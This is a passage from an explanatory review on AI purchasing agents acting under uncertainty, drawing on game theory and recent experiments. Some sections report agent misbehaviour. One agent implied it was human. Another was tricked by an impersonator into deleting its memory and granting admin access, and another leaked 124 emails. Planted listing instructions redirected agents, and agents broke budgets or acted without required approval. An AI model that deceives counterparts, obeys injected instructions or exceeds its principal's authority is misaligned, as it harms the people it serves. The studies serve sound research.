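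The models had enough answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Most models had also understood the task, since their written reasoning usually mentioned choosing something obscure. But two copies that follow the same reasoning can easily arrive at the same obscure answer. Raising the models' randomness setting helped copies differ but made them worse at matching.

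Buyers' agents could have the same problem, although the experiment didn't involve a market. If a hundred companies' agents share a model and each looks for a quiet day to order seals, many may pick the same day. Each could know the exact number of rivals and still pick a crowded day because it treats them as independent decision-makers.

### Telling an agent who it faces

In the main experiment, the instructions told each model that the other player was another language model. Ballestero and colleagues then repeated the experiment, telling the models that they faced an identical copy or "another person". A separate model read their reasoning and classified what they seemed to believe about the other player's identity. Many of the texts didn't mention it, and when they did, the models had mostly accepted the instructions. The models' choices barely changed. Believing that they faced a copy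 raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and lowered it by 2 points when they had to differ. The effect of facing a person was no larger.

The other player's identity matters much more in a game where people and machines have different reputations. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess a number between 0 and 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone is rational, and this is common knowledge, everyone guesses 0. Guesses by 21 of the models clearly depended on the opponent. These 21 models had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, whether or not the instructions described the AI opponents as "like you".

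Kim takes this as a sign of self-awareness, but knowledge of past experiments is a simpler explanation. Researchers have run this game on people for three decades, and the most common guesses fall between about 22 and 33. Two thirds of that is roughly 15 to 22, so a model trained on reports of those experiments would sensibly guess 20 against people. Comparing a model's guesses against other AI models with its guesses against models like itself is a better test of self-knowledge, and the average gap there was only about one point. Guessing 0 against any AI can also be a mistake, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models in the study, typically guessed 50 regardless of its opponent.

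Small changes in wording can affect an agent's play as much as who its opponent is. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play 20 rounds of a game in which contributing points to a common pool helped the pair but cost the contributor. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. With instructions to put the common good first, all four contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 instead contributed about three points more, out of ten, if they thought they were playing themselves. Most of the differences shrank to less than one point after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

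People can also be wrong about whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants played a communication game with another person or with GPT-5, then said who they thought their partner was. Only 12% took GPT-5 for a person when it used its default instructions, but 59% did when the researchers gave it instructions, which participants never saw, to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Participants recognized human partners as people 84% of the time.

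### Project Deal

An agent that knows its counterpart is an AI may still not know how capable that AI is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a small market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting the employees.

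Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and in it the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants learned how the runs differed only after filling in a survey about the results.

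In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher initial asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

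The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in three.

Because participants were randomly assigned their models, the experiment is good evidence that a hidden difference in capability can affect prices. It also shows that customer satisfaction doesn't prove an agent is good. It is weaker evidence about ordinary markets, because the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading small items with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. A firm's purchasing department might compare prices and spot a weak agent, or a hostile seller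 might take far more than a few dollars from one. The experiment also didn't test whether agents could recognise a weaker counterpart, or whether they would have bargained differently if they had known they faced one.

One Claude agent gave the misleading impression that it was human. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person on the internet. The other side can therefore be misled about its counterpart even when nobody plans to deceive it.

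### One firm under three names

Sellers can also deliberately mislead an agent about who it is dealing with. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to know whether seals are scarce this month and thinks the odds are even. Sellers quote a high price 90% of the time when seals are scarce and 30% of the time when they are plentiful. The agent asks three sellers, and all quote high. If they are separate firms, each quote multiplies the odds of scarcity by three, and the probability rises to 27/28, or 96%. If one firm sent the same quote under three names, the agent has heard from only one seller, and the probability should be 75%.

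The agent could read every quote correctly and still be far too confident, so it might accept a bad price instead of looking further. Three honest firms could cause a milder version of this problem if their pricing agents shared a model and misread the market in the same way.

### Strangers taken for the principal

An agent can also be wrong about whom it works for. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, long-term memory and a shared chat server, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, including some people the owner had never mentioned to the agent.

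One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed in their existing channel that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent couldn't see the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

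In that case, the agent was wrong about who was giving the orders. Agents in the study also failed in other ways. They carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful, even when the owner had nothing to gain. When a researcher who wasn't the owner claimed to be in a hurry, one agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the agent had mistaken the researcher for its owner. An agent needs to know whose requests it should follow as well as who is making them.

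These are case studies of early systems, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. The agents also resisted some attempts. In one case, an agent warned another that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two worked out a safer policy.

Attackers can exploit flaws in the software that connects agents whichever model an agent uses, so a better model would not prevent every case of mistaken identity. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found 33 security flaws in this software across three systems that let AI agents find services and make payments. Some systems accepted a directory listing without checking that nobody had tampered with it. Some took a payment address from an untrusted source without checking that it belonged to the right party, so an agent could choose a suitable supplier and agree a fair price but still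 pay someone else.

The model matters more when a false listing contains instructions aimed at the agent. In Louck's 1,440 trials of eight models, some followed the planted instructions almost every time, while others never did. But only six of the 33 flaws concern false listings or payment addresses. The largest group, with 13 flaws, involves systems that have some form of login but don't properly limit what a user can do afterwards. Identity checks would help with impostors, but a counterpart with a genuine name could still exceed its authority. Louck demonstrated some flaws on running systems and established others by analysing the code. This work used the platforms' default settings, so a company that allowed payments only to approved addresses would have some extra protection.

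## Not knowing what the outcomes are or what they are worth

The purchasing agent can know who it is dealing with and still misjudge how a deal will affect the pump company. Suppose two honest sellers offer to deliver the same 10,000 seals on the same date. One asks for 90 and the other for 80, in hundreds of dollars. The cheaper contract has a clause that lets the seller share the pump company's order records with its other customers. Some of those customers also make pumps, and what they learn from the records will cost the pump company 30.

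The agent compares the prices, signs the contract priced at 80 instead of the one priced at 90, and records a gain of 10. It compares the prices correctly but leaves out a further cost of 30 that comes with the cheaper contract. The company therefore spends 110, which is 20 more than if it had paid 90.

### Four ways to miss the cost

The cost could be missing for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

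| Problem | How it could arise with the data clause |
|---|---|
| Unknown value | The agent understands the clause but doesn't know whether sharing the records will cost the company 30 or nothing |
| Unlisted outcome | The agent has never considered that a seller might share order records |
| Unsettled ranking | The company has never decided whether it would rather keep its records private or save 10 |
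| Meaning fixed later | The clause allows sharing for "reasonable business purposes", and only a court can settle whether that includes sharing with rivals |

Standard games with incomplete information, which Harsanyi introduced, can represent only some of these cases. The definition in *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) requires the theorist to list every state that affects payoffs, give each state a probability, and assign a number to every outcome.

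An unknown value fits this definition easily. If the clause costs 30 with probability q, the cheaper contract costs 80 + 30q on average, which is less than the other contract's 90 when q is below one third. At q = 1/4, the agent should sign the cheaper contract, which saves 2.5 on average. If it could first find out whether the clause will cost 30, it would save 10 three times in four and pay 90 the fourth time, for an average saving of 7.5, so finding out is worth up to 5.

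An unlisted outcome doesn't fit because, as with the dock strike, the agent has no state to attach a probability to. Feinberg's model of unawareness covers the case where the seller chooses later whether to share the records. In that case, the agent's expected payoffs are those it would get if the seller kept the records private.

A payoff function assigns each outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or tied. It therefore can't represent a company that hasn't decided how to rank them. If the company valued privacy and a saving of 10 equally, it would prefer a saving of 11 to privacy, but an undecided company might hesitate just as much over 11. The theorist could list several possible rankings and treat them as types, but that assumes the company already has one of them and the agent only needs to discover it.

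A game model can include a contract term whose meaning a court will settle later, if the theorist can list the possible rulings and give each a probability. The ruling is then a chance event at the end of the game. If the court is equally likely to allow or forbid sharing with rivals, the cheaper contract costs 95 on average, so the agent should pay 90 instead. The model fails if the ruling could depend on something nobody has thought of.

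The ruling may also depend on what the agent saw when it signed. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), the agent's own record is the only record of the terms displayed at that moment, and payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it. The paper describes a benchmark for merchants that rates each thing a buyer needs to know, such as the total price or the return terms, as determinate, indeterminate or unknown from what the merchant has published. A purchase passes only if everything is determinate. The benchmark measures how often merchants leave an outcome unsettled, not how well agents handle unsettled outcomes.

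A court might have to decide whether the clause binds the pump company at all. Hadfield and Koh note that the law usually holds principals responsible only for what their agents had actual or apparent authority to do. It is unclear how this would apply to software told simply to buy some seals, and they think new rules will probably be needed.

### When nobody can give the odds

The agent may know that sharing the records could cost 30 or nothing but have no evidence for a value of q. Two companies' agents might then guess different values. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* allows for conflicting beliefs, but the theorist still has to specify what each player believes. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) instead derives the beliefs from the players' attitude to uncertainty.

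His model has players, actions, a finite set of possible states, and a payoff for each player in every combination of actions and state. Nobody has any evidence about which state is real, and this is common knowledge. In his example, an attacking general can march through the hills or the valley, and a defending general can guard only one of them. A storm would destroy an army attacking through the hills. Each general's payoff is his chance of winning, and the table shows when the defender wins.

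| | Attack through the hills | Attack through the valley |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard the hills** | Defender wins | Defender loses |
| **Guard the valley** | Defender wins only in a storm | Defender wins |

If both generals gave calm weather the same probability P, this would be a standard game. In equilibrium, the defender would guard the hills with probability P/(1 + P), and the attacker would go there with probability 1/(1 + P). When P is one half, these probabilities are one third and two thirds.

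Konczer's generals have no P, so he uses regret, the gap between what a choice earns and what the best choice would have earned if the player had known the weather. His solution has two requirements:

- Each general's strategy is a best response, given his own private probability of calm weather.
- That private probability is the one that makes his expected regret as large as possible.

Konczer calls this an extended equilibrium, which differs from Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium. He proved that every finite game of this kind has one. The generals' game has exactly one, in which the defender guards the hills 29% of the time and the attacker goes there 59% of the time. The defender acts as if calm weather had a probability of 71%, and the attacker as if it had a probability of 41%, so each treats the weather that suits him less as more likely. The defender expects to win with a probability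 of 59% and the attacker with a probability of 29%. These add up to 88%, even though one of them is certain to win.

No shared value of P would produce the same behaviour. With a shared P, the defender guards the hills exactly as often as the attacker chooses the valley, but here the defender guards the hills 29% of the time and the attacker chooses the valley 41% of the time.

If each general instead judged his plans by the worst weather for them, the defender would always guard the valley, and the attacker would go through the hills no more than half the time. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) shows how risk aversion can represent beliefs that don't come from a common prior, so someone who saw only the generals' choices might not be able to tell whether they disagreed about the weather or disliked risk.

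The choice between the two seal contracts shows how much depends on attitude, even with no opponent.

| How the agent treats the unknown cost | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes even odds | 95 against 90 | Pays 90 |
| Looks at the worst case | 110 against 90 | Pays 90 |
| Looks at the best case | 80 against 90 | Pays 80 |
| Minimises the largest expected regret | A regret of 20 if it pays 80 and sharing is costly, or 10 if it pays 90 and sharing is harmless | Pays 80 one time in three |

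In the last row, randomising keeps the expected regret at about 6.7 whether or not sharing is costly. A company might not want its agent to decide at random whether to share its order records. If it could not randomise, an agent following the same rule would pay 90, because its largest regret would then be only 10.

All four agents have the same information, so reading it more carefully wouldn't bring them into agreement. The company would have to tell its agent how cautious to be. Konczer also proved that no player in his equilibrium becomes certain of a single state if the state affects what that player should do. This helps guard against false confidence, but it applies only to states on the list, so it doesn't help an agent that has never thought of data sharing.

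### Instructions as an incomplete contract

According to an argument from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), the company can't tell the agent what it wants in every possible situation, so it can't avoid all this that way. The paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training, but Hadfield and Koh applied its argument to agents that shop for people.

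The argument starts from the economists' ideal of a complete contingent contract. It would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent would always do best by doing what the principal wanted. Economists and lawyers have long agreed that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee everything, thinking through and drafting each term takes time, and some facts can't be proved to a court. The parties may also plan to renegotiate later or expect a court to fill the gaps. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

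Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then argue that the people who design AI rewards face most of the same limits. Designers can't list every situation either, and current methods can't teach some of what designers care about. The two researchers conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as an accident.

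Two of the reasons for incomplete contracts apply directly to the data clause. First, a party with private information may keep quiet about a gap. A seller that profits from order records has no reason to ask whether the buyer minds sharing them. Second, some goals are easier to measure than others. Economists have shown that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from things the tests don't measure. An agent rewarded for low prices has a similar reason to neglect privacy, so weakening that reward could make the company better off, even though price is the one thing it can measure exactly.

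Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts with so many gaps still work because outside norms and institutions fill the gaps. They compare a robot and a human mover, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The mover walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for a broken one, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her employer knows that she knows this, so he can hire her without listing every object she might break.

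One objection is that an AI agent may have no such norms to draw on. It doesn't fear for its reputation or feel guilt, and fining it makes little sense if it owns nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this and treat it as the main problem to solve. They don't think developers could just install a list of human norms, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that somebody needs urgently, or the vase might be sacred to the people waiting for it. An agent would need to predict how a particular community would judge an action, and count a bad judgement as a reason against it.

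Language models have probably solved part of this problem because, unlike the robot in the example, they have learned from a huge amount of writing about how people expect each other to behave. But a model can describe a norm without giving it weight. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent handed 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner. If asked, it might well have explained correctly why people keep their employer's email private. Common knowledge may also be lacking, since a company may have little idea how its agent would fill a gap, whereas the mover's employer can predict how she would.

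Hadfield and Koh still treated this as an open problem in 2025. They ask how to build agents that can fill gaps as people do, and when an agent should refer the decision to a person instead. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the related question of how to treat actions that a contract can't cover when people delegate decisions to an AI that may be misaligned.

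### Breaking limits that the agent knows

Most experiments on AI bargaining give the agent a clear limit and count how often the agent breaks it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and each was told to reject any deal that broke its limit. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where no deal could satisfy both limits.

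| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These rates don't measure how agents handle any of the four problems. Each agent knew its own limit and could check a price against it, so a breach meant it had failed to follow instructions or compare two numbers. All nine models are also old now.

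Agents could stay within the budget and still get the buyer a bad deal. When the budget was above the retail price, some paid more than retail, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. The agents had been told to get the lowest possible price, but several models seemed to accept any price the buyer could afford.

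*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an unknown value. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer can resell each unit for 60 but doesn't know exactly how many customers will come. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the seller offers 40 units for 2,200. If every unit sold, the buyer would make 2,400 − 2,200 = 200. But demand will fall short of 40 about half the time, so the buyer will sell only about 36 units on average. That brings in 2,160, for an expected loss of 40.

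In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. In 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, one side agreed to a deal it should have expected to lose money on, compared with 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rate averaged 0.6% for three mid-range models and was zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the last three bargained with each other, only three of 1,440 deals were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

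In 109 of the 138 bad deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Liang and Xu can't say whether these buyers miscalculated or ignored an instruction to reject losing deals. The better models' results are good evidence that they can work out an uncertain value from known odds. However, the prompts gave the agents every price and probability they needed. An agent that calculated perfectly would still sign the contract with the data clause if it left the clause out of the calculation.

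A limit on price wouldn't catch the mistake either. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, counts a violation when an agent accepts a price that would leave its side worse off than no deal. If the seals were worth 100 to the pump company, a price of 80 would pass that check, even though the contract really costs 110. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), the agents' instructions forbid them to accept a contract that leaves a price, quantity or payment unspecified. This protects against the gaps that the instructions' writer anticipated, and the seal contract has none of them.

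### Unread clauses and undecided principals

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes test cases much closer to the data clause. In one, an agent that controls a computer handles a lease, and it fails if it scrolls to the signature block and signs without reviewing the terms or warning the user. Other cases involve an employment agreement, a talent management contract and a box marked "I have read and agree".

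These cases test how the agent handles unlisted outcomes, but a failure could have more than one cause. The agent may never have considered that the lease might contain a harmful term, or it may have considered this and skipped the reading to finish sooner. In some cases the user describes the document as a standard contract from people they trust, so the agent may have decided that the user didn't want a review. The two-copy test described earlier, with a question about hidden terms, would help separate these explanations.

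Pressure to finish can also affect agents that have noticed a problem. The shopping agents in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) are told to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless they truly need to. Some users have a concern that the product information doesn't settle, so the value of the purchase to them is unknown. A second, cheaper model therefore reads only the concern and the product information. If the information isn't enough, the software lets the agent ask for confirmation but not buy.

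*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is the most direct test of an agent that doesn't fully know its principal's wishes. In it, 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales for a simulated principal. Each agent knew which offers it could accept on its own and which it must refuse, and it had to ask the principal before accepting anything in between. It also needed the principal's approval to share some documents. The table gives results for eight of the models.

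| Model | Correct result with no serious breach | Agreed to terms worse than the limit | Acted without a required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 6% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 26% | 9% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 3% | 20% |

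A simple program that asked when it should and kept the principal's secrets got the correct result without a breach 92% of the time, so the task was feasible. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Breaches include revealing private facts or the principal's limit, so agents exceeded their authority less often than that.

In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that followed, 15% were worse than the new limit, and most of those would have been acceptable under the old one. The agents that made these agreements may have been acting on outdated information about what the principal wanted, although they had access to the new limit.

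Liu tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low and left out the leading commercial models, so stronger agents may do much better. His simulated principal is also unusually easy to consult, because it answers at once, always has a preference, and gives the same answer to the same question until the limit changes. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent will ask about a preference that already exists. A pump company that had never thought about its order records might need a week to answer, and its purchasing manager and lawyer might disagree.

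## Not knowing when the interaction ends

An agent that knows what every outcome is worth may still not know how long its dealings with a counterpart will last. Suppose the pump company orders seals from the same seller every month. The seller can ship good seals or poor ones, and the purchasing agent can pay in full or find an excuse to withhold part of the payment. Each side acts before seeing what the other has done. Shipping good seals and paying in full count as cooperating, and the alternatives as defecting.

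| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Purchasing agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that most experiments use. Theorists write T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round. Over many months, the prospect of future cooperation can outweigh that gain, so the number of months left matters.

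### Why a known last round undoes the earlier ones

Suppose it is common knowledge that there will be exactly ten orders, one a month. In the tenth month neither side has any future business to protect, so both defect. In the ninth month, both know they will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier month. Each side ends up with 10 points over the ten months, when steady cooperation would have given each 30.

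Each step back in the argument requires an agent to know more about the other. To defect in the tenth month, the purchasing agent only has to understand its own payoffs. To defect in the ninth, it must also know that the seller's agent will defect in the tenth. To defect in the eighth, it must also know that the seller's agent knows the purchasing agent will defect in the tenth, and so on. Doubt at any of these levels can stop the reasoning before it reaches the first month.

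### When each round might be the last

Now suppose nobody knows how many orders there will be, but after each one, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. No order is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point.

Suppose the seller's agent cooperates until the purchasing agent defects, and then defects for good. If the purchasing agent always cooperates, its expected total is

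R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A player that defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, there is one later round on average, so the gain and the expected loss are equal.

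Permanent defection is the harshest punishment either side can inflict, so if δ is below the threshold, no equilibrium has both sides cooperating in every round. Above the threshold such an equilibrium exists, but the players may not reach it. Both sides defecting in every round is also an equilibrium for any value of δ, because neither gains by cooperating if it expects the other always to defect.

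An agent that is wrong about δ can place it on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the purchasing agent believes each order has a 25% chance of being the last, when the real chance is 75%. It expects 12 points from cooperating and 8 from defecting, so it cooperates. The table shows what each plan is actually worth against the same seller, and how many points the agent would lose by making the opposite mistake.

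| Real chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect | Agent's mistaken belief | What it does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 / 0.75 = 4 | 5 + 0.25 / 0.75 = 5.33 | 25% | Cooperates | 1.33 |
| 25% | 3 / 0.25 = 12 | 5 + 0.75 / 0.25 = 8 | 75% | Defects | 4 |

In the first case, the agent gives up a quarter of what it could have earned. The agent does worse if the seller knows the real odds and defects from the start. It then gets nothing in the first month and defects afterwards, for an expected total of 0.33 instead of 1.33. With these payoffs, wrongly expecting an early end is the worse mistake because there is more future cooperation to lose.

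The agent may find it hard to correct either mistake in time. The clearest evidence of how long a relationship will last comes when it ends, which is too late to use with the same seller. An agent that kept records of many sellers could do better. If it expected a quarter of relationships to end after a single order and three quarters did, it would soon have good reason to revise its estimate.

### Nine rounds of cooperation by mistake

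Two players can also cooperate when everyone knows which round is last, if they are wrong about each other. *Games with Unawareness* gives an example in which two players play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. If all this were common knowledge, both players would defect in every round, by backward induction, and get nothing.

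In the example, both players know they can defect, but each believes the other has never thought of it. Each realises that the first defection will reveal the option, after which both will defect until the end. A player who plans to defect first in round k therefore expects 2(k − 1) + 3 points in total. This is 3 points if the player defects in the first round, 19 in the ninth and 21 in the tenth, so both players wait.

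They cooperate for nine rounds and then both defect in the tenth, each surprised by the other's defection. Each gets 18 instead of the 21 they expected. Their mistake about what the other player knew still leaves each of them 18 points better off than common knowledge would have, whereas the same kind of mistake left both players worse off in the earlier example with Alice's secret action.

Feinberg also considers players who are one step better informed. Each knows that both have thought of defecting, but believes the other thinks they are the only one who has. Each therefore expects the other to cooperate until round ten, and plans to defect from round nine, for an expected 2 × 8 + 3 = 19 points. Both defect in the last two rounds and get 16 points each, 2 fewer than they would get without the extra knowledge.

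### Models that know the odds of another round

Researchers have tested whether language models respond to the continuation probability when they know it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments pitted two language models against ten simple programmed strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Before every move, the researchers told the models the probability that the match would end after that round. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

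| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The threshold for these payoffs is a 50% chance of ending. Gemini cooperated most of the time below it and almost never above it. GPT-4o-mini also had the right number but played as if it had the wrong one. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

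The models' written explanations suggest why. In a sample from that tournament, Gemini referred to the length of the match in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o-mini in only 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, but cooperated because doing so might build trust if it continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models are small and now old. The results show that an agent can have the correct odds and still not give them the right weight, but they don't show how common this is among current models.

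Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models a version of an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run on people. Some games had a fixed number of rounds, and others had a known chance of continuing after each round. The researchers gave both kinds of game the same average length. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

| Average number of rounds | People, fixed length | People, chance of continuing | Models, fixed length | Models, chance of continuing |
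|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the threshold was (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 54%. An average of two rounds corresponds to a continuation probability of 50%, just below the threshold, and an average of four corresponds to 75%, well above it. People cooperated more as the probability rose from 50% to 75%, but five of the six models cooperated slightly or clearly less, and the sixth barely changed.

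The first row compares two descriptions of the same one-round game. The models cooperated twice as often when the instructions said the probability of a second round was zero as when they said the game had one round. Most of that difference came from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every game described with a zero probability, but in only 37.5% of those described as having one round. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated under any of the conditions. The averages therefore combine some models that cooperated regardless of the odds of another round and others that hardly ever cooperated, whatever the odds.

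### Models that know the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of play near a known end. It includes 7,668 ten-round games by 25 models, covering prisoner's dilemmas and related problems, such as whether to contribute to a shared pot. The instructions gave the total number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

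| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in most games to cooperating in none. Affonso compares this with a 1982 theory by David Kreps and colleagues. They showed that players can rationally cooperate for most of a finite game if each has even a small doubt about whether the other is the kind of player who returns cooperation. Each then has a reputation worth protecting until close to the end. The players in Feinberg's example are certain of something false, but a modest doubt can have a similar effect.

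A simpler explanation is that the models could have expected their opponent to copy their moves, which requires no theory of reputation. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models, including Gemini 3 Pro, only against scripted opponents, one of which played tit for tat. Against that opponent, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. Other scripted opponents always defected, so some of the decline in cooperation after round one was probably retaliation rather than concern about the end.

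The Claude models are harder to interpret. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, but three of the four advanced Claude models cooperated in more than half. Because their explanations refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, but he accepts that they may not have applied backward induction. The samples are small, with 72 games for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro.

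A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, behaved differently again in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). It contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when its instructions gave a chance that the game would continue than when they gave a fixed number of rounds. But when the instructions identified the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. It responded to whether the ending was fixed or uncertain, but did not reason back from the last round. The study suggests that this reasoning may appear only in larger models.

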